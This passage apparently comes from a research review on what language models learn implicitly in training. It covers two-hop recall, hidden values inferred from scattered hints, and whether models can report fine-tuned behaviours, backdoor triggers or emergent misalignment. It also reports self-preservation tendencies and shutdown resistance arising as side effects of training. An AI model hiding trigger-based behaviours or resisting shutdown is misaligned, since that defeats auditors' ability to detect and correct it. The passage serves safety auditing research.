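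OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps as they get better at predicting text in their main training, and with some changes to their architecture. According to draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers more than once. Looping could help with two-hop questions, because the model could still look up a fact stored in an early layer after finishing the first lookup. GPT-6 Astra can reliably solve a puzzle that takes at least three steps. It has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after (Tesla), count the letters in his surname (five) and find the element with that atomic number (boron), all before writing its first word. The earlier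 GPT-5.6 Sol usually gets this puzzle wrong.

### Why the two designs disagree

Memorised answers probably inflated some of the older results on real facts, but they are unlikely to explain Greenblatt's. Part of the disagreement may reflect the age of the models. GPT-4 got fewer than 10% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions right, so it is less surprising that GPT-4o failed to join two invented facts after Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned it on them. GPT-4o was the strongest of the four models they fine-tuned this way. It is still unknown whether the models of late 2026 could join two invented facts.

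Model strength can't explain everything, however, because Llama 3 8B failed when both facts were invented and succeeded when only one was. How a model learned the facts must matter too. Fine-tuning on a few dozen wordings of a fact is enough for a model to recall it, but may not be enough for the model to connect it to other facts.

An auditor often asks about something a model learned late, such as facts from company documents a developer used to fine-tune it. If the question combines such a fact with common knowledge, the closest match is the experiment with one invented and one real fact. If it combines two facts from the same late training, the experiments with two invented facts are a closer match, and the auditor should expect immediate answers to fail. Greenblatt's scores would probably be too optimistic in either case, because they apply to facts that appeared many times in training.

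### What a wrong immediate answer is worth

A questioner might forbid written reasoning to make sure the model recalls the answer rather than working it out. With a two-hop question, a wrong answer is then very weak evidence that the model lacks the facts.

Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a model holds both facts or lacks at least one, and that a model lacking a fact always answers wrongly. If a model that holds both would answer correctly 31% of the time, as Opus 4 did, then after one wrong answer the probability that it holds both is

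(0.5 × 0.69) / (0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 41%.

The wrong answer lowers the auditor's estimate only from 50% to 41%. With Gemini 3 Pro's success rate of 60%, the estimate would fall to 29%. If the model learned both facts late and separately, it might do no better than chance even when it holds them, and the wrong answer would then not change the estimate.

Asking for each fact separately, in the order in which the model probably learned it, is more informative. If the model gives both facts but gets the combined question wrong, the problem is in joining them. Allowing written reasoning is another good check, although a model can still fail if one of the steps reverses the order in its training text, as may have happened with Hu's models. If written reasoning has to be forbidden, the questioner can still repeat the question or add filler, which nearly doubled Opus 4's score on two-hop questions.

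## Conclusions drawn from hints scattered across training data

Each of the two facts needed to answer a two-hop question appears in some training document. A model may also learn something that no document states, if many documents each contain a small hint of it. This is a problem for developers who try to keep dangerous information out of a model by deleting the passages that state it, because the hints may remain.

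In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can combine hints scattered across their training data. They call this inductive out-of-context reasoning, because the model draws a conclusion from many observations in training, none of which are in the prompt. Evans points out that the reasoning could happen during training or while the model computes its answer.

Each experiment has a hidden value *z*, such as the identity of a city. Researchers generate training documents that all depend on *z* without stating it, and test questions that also depend on *z* but look nothing like the documents. They fine-tune a model on the documents, then ask it the questions without letting it write out any reasoning.

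A model can get some of these questions right by luck. For example, it might answer Paris when asked to name an unknown city because Paris is famous. For most questions, the researchers therefore compared the probability the model gave the right answer with a baseline, the average probability it gave that same answer when the question was about a randomly chosen codename. If a model trained on 19 functions has learned all 19 definitions but not which name goes with which, it will score about 1 in 19, the same as its baseline.

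### Finding Paris from distances

In the city experiment, the hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, under codenames such as "City 50337". Each training example gave the distance or compass direction between a hidden city and a known one. One example placed City 50337 16,900 km from Sydney, and another placed it 11,800 km from Santiago. The researchers shifted each distance at random by up to 200 km and then rounded it, so that the model couldn't match it to a memorised figure.

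These two distances don't identify the city, as the true figures for Paris and London show.

| | From Sydney | From Santiago | From Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 16,960 km | 11,650 km | 3,210 km |
| London | 16,990 km | 11,670 km | 3,510 km |

Both cities fit the examples for Sydney and Santiago. The distance to Cairo distinguishes them better, but a noisy figure of 3,400 km could still fit either one. To identify Paris, a model has to combine distances to places in many directions.

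The researchers compared each hidden place with 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 km away, and worded each question in five ways. Together with a few comparisons between the hidden places, this gave 25,225 examples. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on these examples ten times, with new codenames each time. For distant cities that were not in the training data, the models' distance estimates were off by 283 km on average.

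The models gave the right name 56% of the time when asked which city a codename stood for. When choosing a common local food from five options, they put a probability of 57% on the right answer, even though the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The food question takes an extra step because the model has to get from the city to its country's cooking.

Several choices made the task easier. The prompt stated that the codenames stood for real cities and instructed the model to answer truthfully, so the model didn't have to work out that there was a city to find. The 56% also leaves out refusals. The researchers chose famous cities because obscure ones didn't work. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Wrong answers like this still identify the right country, so an auditor shouldn't dismiss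 them.

### Using a value and naming it

The city experiment was one of five. The table compares how well GPT-3.5 could state each hidden value with how well it could use it.

| Task | Training examples | Stating the value | Using the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Distances and directions | 56% | 57% (local food, five options) |
| Coins | Single flips of fair and biased coins | Low, but above the baseline | Above the baseline on which way a coin leans |
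| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of 19 functions | About 65% for *x* − 1, none for *x* + 5 | 6 points above the baseline when chaining functions, 20 when adding or subtracting them |
| Mixtures | Inputs and outputs of two unnamed functions | Low, but above the baseline | Above the baseline on the largest or smallest possible output |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | About 80% (guessing: 50%) | Above the baseline in every test |

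The two columns are hard to compare directly because naming a city without a list of options is harder than choosing a food from a list. Still, some tasks show a clear gap between using a value and naming it.

In the mixtures task, each model trained on two of five functions, such as *x* − 1 and 3*x*. Each training example showed three inputs and their outputs, all from the same function, without naming the function. The models learned to produce the outputs almost perfectly in this format. But they usually couldn't identify the two functions from a list of all five, although they did better than the baseline.

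The coin experiment shows one reason for such a gap. Each model saw flips of four coins, two fair and two biased in opposite directions. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time for half of the models and 80% for the other half. Telling a 70% bias from an 80% bias with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, and each training document showed only one. GPT-4 learned enough to bet sensibly and to tell biased coins from fair ones, but it did no better than GPT-3.5 when asked for the exact bias.

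The models had also learned too strong a bias. After training on coins with an 80% bias, they predicted the favoured side more than 90% of the time, so a model that reported this accurately would have been marked wrong. Treutlein and colleagues therefore rescored the free-form answers against the bias the models had learned. GPT-4's score rose but GPT-3.5's fell, so the mismatch can't fully explain the wrong answers.

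When the models had to choose between 70% and 80%, all of them preferred 80%, so their answers alone did not show that they had learned anything about the size of the bias. But the models that had trained on 80% coins preferred that answer more strongly. By comparing the probabilities the models assigned to the answers, the researchers could tell which coins 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models had trained on.

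### Functions the models could not define

In the functions task, GPT-3.5 was trained on code that applied a function with a meaningless six-letter name to a number and printed the result. Afterwards it could often define a simple function correctly, even though no training example had contained a definition. Accuracy varied widely between functions. It defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but never defined *x* + 5 correctly, and it did poorly on functions that both multiply and add, such as 3*x* + 2.

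For *x* + 5, the models often answered *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3. They seem to have learned that the function adds a small number, but they couldn't state which one. The researchers don't know why *x* − 1 was so much easier. Unfamiliarity probably isn't the reason, because GPT-3.5 could define functions as unusual as *x* + 883 in a separate experiment. Some failures came from the codenames. If a name began with "py", the model sometimes answered with the kind of text Python prints to identify a function in memory.

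The models could also find an input that would make a function produce a given output, although training had only gone from input to output. This looks like an exception to the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model can use what it already knows about inverses. Once it has learned that a function subtracts 1, it can add 1 to recover the input, but knowing arithmetic doesn't help it get from "A Journey Through Time" to the invented director Daphne Barrington.

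The parity task has the best score for stating a value, but it may be easier than it looks. Each training example added four, five or six variables, drawn from a set of eight with repeats allowed, and gave 1 if the total was odd and 0 if it was even. Repeats cancel in pairs, so *A* + *A* + *B* + *B* + *C* is odd exactly when *C* is 1. If the three lengths were equally common, about 6% of the examples revealed the value of a single variable this way. Asking for one variable's value is also close to the training task, since it is a sum with one term.

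In Llama 3 models trained on the parity task, the ability to state a value did not always match the ability to use it. The version with 8 billion weights was better at stating the variables' values, and the one with 70 billion was better at using them in other code.

### Why the prompt was no substitute

In the reversal curse experiments, models did much better with facts in their prompt than with the same facts in their weights. Treutlein and colleagues found the opposite. When they gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt, it did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks, and it essentially failed on cities, coins and parity.

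The difference is probably that reversing a sentence in the prompt is mostly copying, while locating a city from 200 distances takes a long calculation, which the experiment didn't allow the model to write out. Fine-tuning also had thousands of examples for each hidden value, although going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt hardly helped.

The researchers take this as evidence that the models worked out the hidden values during training. If a model can't find the answer in one pass with 200 examples in its prompt, it is unlikely to be recalling training examples and solving the problem when someone asks. The argument is reasonable but indirect, and the researchers chose the tasks to suit fine-tuning.

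GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks for which both were fine-tuned. On coins, mixtures and parity, it was no better at the training task, so it must have been better at applying what it learned to new questions. More recent models might do better, but the newest models in published tests of these five tasks are from 2024 and 2025.

### One vector in place of many inferences

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that training on distances can produce an answer about food because the model learns a shortcut. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on versions of the cities and functions tasks, and on choices that were consistently risky or consistently safe.

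In principle, what an adapter adds to a layer's output could be different for every input. Wang and colleagues found that it pointed along nearly the same line each time. They took 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from a description of the Battle of Trafalgar, and compared the vectors that the adapter added at each one. Almost all pairs were close to parallel, even though Trafalgar has nothing to do with the training data. The layer was therefore doing something close to

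*h* ≈ *Wx* + *v*,

where *h* is the layer's output for an input *x*, *W* is the original weight matrix and *v* is always the same. Researchers call such a *v* a steering vector, meaning a fixed direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations.

If training uses directions that already exist in the model's activations, that would explain why its effects spread so widely. Suppose the original model has a direction for caution that many of its circuits use. Moving the activations in that direction makes safe choices more likely, which the training rewards, but it also changes the answer to any other question in which caution plays a part. Gradient descent only has to find that direction, so it can change those answers without deducing anything about the questions.

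Two experiments support the account. Wang and colleagues extracted the average vector from a trained adapter, discarded the adapter and added only the vector. The model could still answer some of the new questions, though less reliably. They also trained steering vectors without an adapter, and these worked at least as well as adapters on the risk, cities and functions tasks. The ten tokens closest to the vector that made the model cautious included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also "clarinet". The vectors for cities and functions had no such readable meaning.

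Other results fit less well. A constant vector can't by itself explain the original city experiment, because one model learned five cities at once and would need a different vector for each codename. When Wang and colleagues trained vectors for cities and functions, they added them only where the codename appeared, so the effect depended on the input. The obvious vector for London is the difference between the model's activations for "London" and for the codename, but the trained vectors looked almost nothing like this difference. Repeated runs on the same function also produced vectors unlike each other. This fits poorly with the idea that training finds the model's existing concept, unless many different directions lead to the same concept later in the model's computation.

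Adapters on every layer, the more usual kind, almost completely failed the test questions about cities and functions, while an adapter on one well-chosen layer succeeded. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger adapters fitted the training examples too closely. If so, whether a model can state what its data implied depends on the training method as well as the data. The account also explains little about a task in which the model took risks only when a certain phrase was present. A steering vector was enough to produce that behaviour, but no version of the trained model could report it.

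In a related experiment, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) gave the model even less room to store what it learns. *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning* describes how they added new symbols to two small models and trained only the vectors for those symbols. One test trained the models on comparisons between neighbours in an ordered list, then asked about symbols further apart. With only the minimum information needed, the models did no better than guessing. With a wider variety of examples, average accuracy over all the relations tested rose to 65% for Llama-3-8B and 60% for Mistral-7B, against a baseline of 49%.

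The models were more accurate about symbols that were further apart in the list, even though deducing their order step by step would take more steps. They seem to have placed each symbol on a scale, somewhat like a number, rather than chaining the comparisons together. This fits the idea that a hidden value can end up as a position or direction in the model's activations that the rest of the network can already use.

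### Hints in ordinary training text

All of these experiments used special datasets with thousands of examples on a single theme. Ordinary training text is far more mixed, so the hints about any one fact are harder to combine. Treutlein and colleagues doubted that 2024 models could combine such hints in situations that matter for safety.

Grammar provides some evidence that indirect hints matter in ordinary text too. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) excluded sentences that directly demonstrated a grammatical pattern and looked for the 60,000 other sentences that most influenced how well a model handled it. For all 15 patterns studied, retraining without those 60,000 sentences hurt accuracy more than retraining without a matched random group. Grammar is a favourable case, however, because almost every sentence contains some evidence about it.

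### What narrow data teaches about everything else

The hidden value can also be something about the writer of the training text. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with obsolete names from an 1838 book. The model began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century, even on subjects unrelated to birds. One interpretation is that *z* is the period in which the speaker lives. A speaker from 1838 is much more likely to use the old names than a modern speaker is, and a model that has adopted the older speaker's point of view will answer other questions accordingly.

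According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), a model trained only to match numbers with places, such as 91 with Danzig, later made unprompted references to German nationalism and Nazi-era history. The training data contained no nationalist text. The model presumably picked up on hints such as the name Danzig, the old German name for Gdańsk.

A model can sometimes draw a conclusion from scattered hints without fine-tuning. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, reports that Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler when its prompt contained five to ten harmless biographical facts about him. GPT-3.5 could not identify a hidden city from 200 distances in its prompt, but a familiar person is much easier to recognise from a few facts.

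Studies differ on which models are susceptible. Betley and colleagues found the bird-name effect much weaker in open models than in GPT-4.1. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow kind of bad example, and found that this happened consistently above 200 billion weights but not below 70 billion. However, in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues produced a strong bird-name effect in a model with only 8 billion weights by adding ordinary examples. Training on the old names alone, as someone testing only the suspicious examples would, produced a 19th-century persona in just 8.1% of the model's replies to one particular user name. Mixing in bird names that are still current raised this to 71.9%. The researchers suggest that the contrast led the model to link the persona to that user name instead of to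 the task of naming birds.

### When the obvious guess is wrong

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) shows how hard it is to predict results like the bird-name one in advance, even though that result seems natural in hindsight. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from coastal American states as its favourites and another to name teams from the South, using about 100 examples for each. Terry predicted that the first would become more liberal and the second more conservative.

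Both models moved away from the original model's political views in similar ways, with no clear political lean. For example, both became more supportive of gun rights and abortion. When asked to explain their more extreme ratings, they often contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense. One rated its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9 and then called marriage equality a basic human right. Terry suggests that the training may simply have taught the models to express opinions, since the original usually denies having any. The wider spread of ratings could also be partly noise from damaged models.

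Hunter, Terry and colleagues studied such side effects more systematically in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (October 2026). They trained three models towards each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or risk-taking, and measured how all the other traits changed. They then compared ways of predicting these changes. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation.

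| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| The average change when training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| A forecast by Claude Opus 5.5 | About 0.35 |
| The model's own forecast | About 0.24 |

The 0.58 for other traits means that much of the change had little to do with what the researchers were training. They call this drift, and one model drifted back towards its state before its developers trained it to be an assistant. Drift would also explain why Terry's two sports models changed in the same way.

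Some harmless-sounding traits had worrying side effects in all three models. Training them to cooperate made them more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training them to claim sentience made them more inclined to preserve themselves. Each result comes from a single training run, and the examples of one trait probably contained traces of others, so the link between any two traits is less certain than the overall pattern.

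### Reading the data and then asking

Reading the training data is, by itself, a poor way for an auditor to find hidden facts that a model could have learned and decide what to ask it. No document about City 50337 mentions Paris, or any known city within 2,000 km of it, so searching for suspicious words finds nothing. The auditor could find the city easily, and more reliably than by asking the model, by sorting the documents by codename and doing the geometry. But the auditor would first have to suspect that something could be inferred from the distances.

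Human readers also do badly at predicting changes in behaviour. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine-learning researchers small datasets that looked ordinary but changed a model's behaviour elsewhere, and asked them to choose the effect from a list of eight. The researchers were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets had several effects. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, but when it missed the intended effect, it usually answered that the model would resist being shut down. That was true of 67% of the datasets, so giving that answer every time would have scored higher than the researchers did.

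Training another model on the same data and seeing what changes is more informative. Of the datasets that Ye and colleagues found using a very small model, 72% had the same effect on all five other models they tried, and Hunter and colleagues' best predictor was the same training on different models. The test has to use the whole training mixture, because harmless-looking examples can bring out an effect that the suspicious ones don't have by themselves.

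Asking the model directly is still worthwhile. Direct questions often fail completely when they are two-hop or reversed, but here they produced the right city more than half the time. If the answer is wrong, the auditor can check whether it is close, as *x* + 2 is to *x* + 5 and Istanbul is to Ankara. They can also ask the same question about other codenames to see whether the answer is specific to this one or just the model's default guess. Where a direct question fails, the model may still have learned the hidden value well enough to act on it, as GPT-4 did with the coins, so its bets or choices of local food may depend on that value.

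## Fine-tuned behaviours: when models can describe them and when they cannot

A model can also pick up facts about itself, such as a tendency to take risks, from hints in its training data. To study this, researchers fine-tune a model on examples that show a behaviour but never name it, then ask the model about itself in a new conversation without those examples. Because they chose the behaviour, they can check the answer.

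Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao and colleagues published the first results of this kind in January 2025. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), they found that models fine-tuned to seek or avoid risk could report the new tendency fairly accurately. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that either the models had some access to their own tendencies, or the training that made them take risks may also have made them describe themselves as risk-seeking.

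### Gambles, insecure code and a word game

Bozoukov and colleagues repeated three of the experiments on open models. Besides the model that preferred risky gambles, they fine-tuned one to write code with security flaws and another to play Make Me Say. In this game, the model tries to get the other player to say a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without saying it or revealing the goal.

Afterwards the researchers asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "Do you write secure or insecure code?" For the game, they asked the model to pick out which of ten listed words it wanted the user to say, to give a dictionary definition of the word, or to name a film with the word in its title. The table gives the share of answers they classified as self-aware.

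| Change to the original model | Risk | Code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapter on every layer | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Steering vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Steering vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The smallest possible adapter did nearly as well as the large one, although the researchers picked the best layer for each experiment, which slightly inflates the smaller adapter's results. A single steering vector kept most of the effect.

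Bozoukov and colleagues don't report how the original models answered, so some of these answers might have counted as self-aware without any fine-tuning. Another of their tests gives a rough idea of how many. When they added a vector for risk and asked about code, 18% to 22% of the answers counted as self-aware. When they added a vector for code and asked about risk, 10% or 11% did.

That test also suggests that fine-tuning did not activate a general ability in the model to describe itself. If it had, the risk and code vectors should share a component that helps the model answer both sets of questions. But the two kinds of vector had little in common, and when the researchers removed from the risk vectors what they shared with the code vectors, at least 92% of the answers about risk still counted as self-aware.

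### An explanation without self-knowledge

If fine-tuning mostly adds a constant steering vector, as Wang and colleagues found for the risk task, a model might describe its behaviour correctly without any information about itself. In its last layer, a model scores each possible next word *y* by the dot product *u*(*y*) · *h*, where *h* is the current activation and *u*(*y*) is the word's answer vector. Adding a vector *v* to *h* raises the score of "risk" relative to "safety" by

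(*u*(risk) − *u*(safety)) · *v*.

The activation *h* has dropped out, so the shift is the same for every question. Suppose the original model answers "risk" 5% of the time and "safety" 95%. A shift of 6 multiplies the odds of "risk" by about 400, which raises its probability to 95.5%. Real steering vectors are usually added at an earlier layer, so their effect depends more on the question. But on the deflationary reading of the results, a push that makes gambles more likely could also make the word "risk" more likely, and the model would then describe itself correctly by accident.

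The game fits less well, because a model that plays it well never writes the secret word. But steering a conversation towards rings presumably activates related concepts, which would make the model more likely to pick "ring" from a list of ten words.

On the deflationary reading, fine-tuning should also change statements that aren't about the model. Milano and Marocco (2026) reported such a change in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*. They gave two open models 1,000 everyday situations, each with four numbered responses, and trained some copies to output only the number of a withdrawn or self-blaming response and others to choose suspicious responses. When completing sentences that began with phrases such as "I feel" and "People are", these copies gave more probability to negative or threatening words than copies trained to make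 healthy choices. A broad shift in wording explains this better than self-knowledge does, because a sentence about people in general is not a self-report. However, the test is confounded because the training prompts explicitly asked for the unhealthy option and the responses themselves contained gloomy text.

A better test would also ask a model trained on gambles whether a person or another AI system prefers risk or safety. If its answers about others shift as much as its answers about itself, the self-report contains nothing specific to the model. Bozoukov and colleagues' sample questions are all about the model itself, so their scores can't show whether its self-reports are specific to it.

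The deflationary reading also predicts which behaviours a model should fail to describe. A push towards risk can make the model say "risk", but it can't make the model state the condition under which it takes risks. Training a model to avoid certain words also makes those words less likely when the model needs them to list what it avoids.

### Behaviours that depend on a trigger

Some fine-tuned behaviours appear only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, called a trigger. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to take risks only after a trigger, and it was even worse than the original model at reporting that its behaviour depended on one. Betley, Bao and colleagues had more success getting models to report this.

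Wang and colleagues suggest how a constant vector could produce a behaviour that depends on the prompt. Models use attention to bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The vector may direct the last token's attention to the trigger, which happens to carry information that favours risk. The trigger stopped working when they restored the part of the original model's activations that determines what the last token attends to, which supports this explanation. If they are right, the vector helps the model respond to the trigger when it is present but doesn't contain the trigger, so the model has nothing to report when asked about the trigger in a prompt that doesn't include it.

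Naming the trigger is even harder. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models to misbehave after a trigger, then explained what a trigger was and asked each model to name its own. Neither model made a guess that shared any words with the real trigger, even with up to 200 guesses.

Shen and colleagues attribute the low scores to the reversal curse, because the models had learned to go from the trigger to the behaviour and the question requires the reverse. Adding reversed training examples should have helped, but it raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042. The researchers note that earlier successes with reversed examples involved larger models and simpler triggers. The earlier test was also easier, because it gave the model an example of the bad behaviour and asked what prompt would lead to it, which is close to what the reversed examples teach.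 Shen's models had to name the trigger without seeing the behaviour.

### A ban the model follows but cannot list

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, tested a model trained to avoid five ingredients. Llama 3.1 8B wrote recipes for 900 dishes, and a program replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar with substitutes such as olive oil and maple syrup. Agarwal fine-tuned the model on the edited recipes, which never mentioned a ban. In a second version, Agarwal used reinforcement learning to reward the model for leaving out the five ingredients. The table gives the answers to four questions about 100 new dishes.

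| Question | What the score counts | Original | Trained on recipes | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would you use? | Answers with none of the five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| What would a chef use? | Answers with at least one of the five | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| What would you use, and what would a chef use that you would avoid? | Banned ingredients named, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
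| You have been trained to avoid some ingredients. Which would a chef use but not you? | Answers naming at least one of the five | 65% | 19% | 19% |

The original model's scores on the last two questions can't reflect self-knowledge, because it had no ban to report. It named butter or garlic because chefs often use them. The trained models did have a ban, but they named fewer of the ingredients.

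The answers to the question about a chef suggest why. If a model had learned that it doesn't use garlic itself, it should still say that a chef does. But training made the models less likely to write "garlic" in any context. Agarwal concludes that they learned to suppress the words, which makes it hard for them to list those words as things to avoid. This is what the deflationary reading predicts, except that here training pushed the models away from certain words instead of towards them.

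To try to fix the problem, Agarwal rewarded another copy for leaving out the ingredients when asked what it would use and for including them when asked about a chef. This copy ended up including them almost everywhere, with only about 3% of its recipes free of all five. Yet it named 0.76 of the five as things it would avoid, more than any other version. This is further evidence that the number of ingredients a model named depended on how readily it wrote the words, whether or not it followed the ban.

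Agarwal argues that the ban is still accessible to the model, because its answers about which ingredients it would personally use predicted with 87.8% accuracy whether each one appeared in its recipes. Always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient would be right 77.4% of the time, and the best classifier trained on the model's activations reached 83.8%. But a model that follows the ban in 90% of cases can't have written the recipes behind these figures. Only 19% of them lacked garlic, so at most 19% could have left out all five ingredients. The recipes may have come from the original model, in which case the 87.8% is not evidence about the ban.

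The other results are stronger evidence for the same point. When asked what it would use, the model trained on recipes left out all five banned ingredients for 90% of the dishes, compared with 94% when asked to write a recipe. The model can answer this question without a description of its own behaviour because answering is almost the same task as writing the recipe. An auditor could find the ban by asking what the model would use in many dishes and noticing which common ingredients rarely or never appear.

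Agarwal added 20 examples of the correct self-report to the training data, each listing all five ingredients, but the model still named only 0.16 of them in answer to the two-part question. When the question mentioned the training, however, the share of answers naming at least one ingredient rose from 19% to 43%. The study tested only one model, five ingredients and one wording of each question, so results may differ for other kinds of ban.

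### Reporting how much each factor counts

The deflationary reading works less well when the model has to report many different numbers. Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 decision-makers by giving a name to each of 100 kinds of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, which differed in five attributes such as size and ceiling height. They gave each attribute a random weight *w* between −100 and 100 and scored each option by

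*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅,

where the *x* values are the option's attributes, rescaled so that they are comparable. The option with the higher score was Macbeth's choice. Training showed GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 50 choices for each character and none of the weights.

The researchers then had the models make new choices and estimated from these how much weight they gave each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each one. The correlation between actual and reported weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The original models' reports had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the same weights, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. Nor could the models have inferred the weights from their own choices, because no conversation contained both the choices and the reports. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for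 only about 29% of the variation, so an auditor relying on the reports would learn which attributes matter most but could easily be wrong about any particular one.

A single bias towards certain words couldn't produce 500 different weights. The reports may still not be self-knowledge, because the weights belonged to characters. The model could have learned that Macbeth likes high ceilings in the same way that GPT-3.5 learned that City 50337 was Paris, and then used this fact both to choose for Macbeth and to report his preferences.

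Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe a more general version of this problem. Fine-tuning might make a model's report of a tendency accurate without the tendency causing the report. For example, a model could learn to take risks and, separately, to call itself risk-seeking. They note that Betley, Bao and colleagues had also left open whether their results came from introspection or from two effects of the same training. This matters to an auditor because a stored description may become inaccurate when the model's behaviour changes in an unfamiliar situation. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise the same doubt about the decision weights but accept that the controls against guessing were strong.

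### Why the description can come later than the behaviour

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models, whose parameters are public. Models of every size learned to choose well, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the intended weights and those behind their choices. But only the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report the weights behind its choices. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their choices, and nobody has explained why.

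The largest model also learned to choose long before it could report. At an early checkpoint in a separate training run, the correlation was 0.82 for its choices but only 0.25 for its reports. Three times as far into training, the correlation had risen to 0.92 for choices and 0.83 for reports, although training never included any reports. This suggests that the change that produced the behaviour did not automatically produce the description, since the two should then have improved together.

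Atkinson and colleagues think the difference depends on where the model stores the preferences. When they removed the adapter layer by layer, the later checkpoint lost its preferences five or six layers earlier than the first. Preferences stored near the end of the network can still determine a choice but may come too late for the layers that put them into words, much as a model can retrieve the first fact in a two-hop question too late to look up the second. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model, forcing it to store the preferences early. These versions reported their preferences markedly better than a version with all layers trained.

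They also compared which adapter weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting, in 32 pairs of adapters trained on the same characters. One adapter in each pair reported accurately and the other did not. The similarity between the two patterns of weights, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.34 for the accurate adapters and 0.08 for the others. This counts against the idea that accurate reporting was a separately learned habit. It doesn't show that the model observes its own decisions, because the model could also use a stored fact about Macbeth for both tasks. Some accurate adapters also scored lower than some inaccurate ones, so a low score for one model reveals little about whether to trust its reports.

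An auditor can't assume that a model has learned enough to describe a behaviour just because it shows the behaviour reliably. If a developer stops fine-tuning once the behaviour looks right, the model may not yet be able to report it.

### Harmful models that describe themselves as safe

Some behaviours arise without anyone training for them directly. For example, models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example can become broadly harmful, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether such models describe themselves as harmful. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then fine-tuned them again on correct answers or secure code. The table gives average scores from 0 (harmless) to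 1 (very harmful).

| Fine-tuning | Measured harmfulness | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that asking models about themselves can give useful warnings. But after the second round of training on trivia, the self-ratings fell much further than harmfulness did, mainly in the smaller models. A developer who relied on self-ratings to check a repair would have overestimated how well it worked.

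The wording also affected the results. The models trained on trivia described themselves as harmful most strongly when choosing between two traits and least strongly when giving a number. The self-rating averages these with two other methods. In one, the model answers an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait. This method helps check the deflationary reading because the model doesn't have to write "harmful", but the averages don't show how much its results contributed.

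Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that self-descriptions can also be completely wrong. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned AI system or a misaligned one.

| Fine-tuning data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts | Chose the misaligned description |
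|---|---|---|
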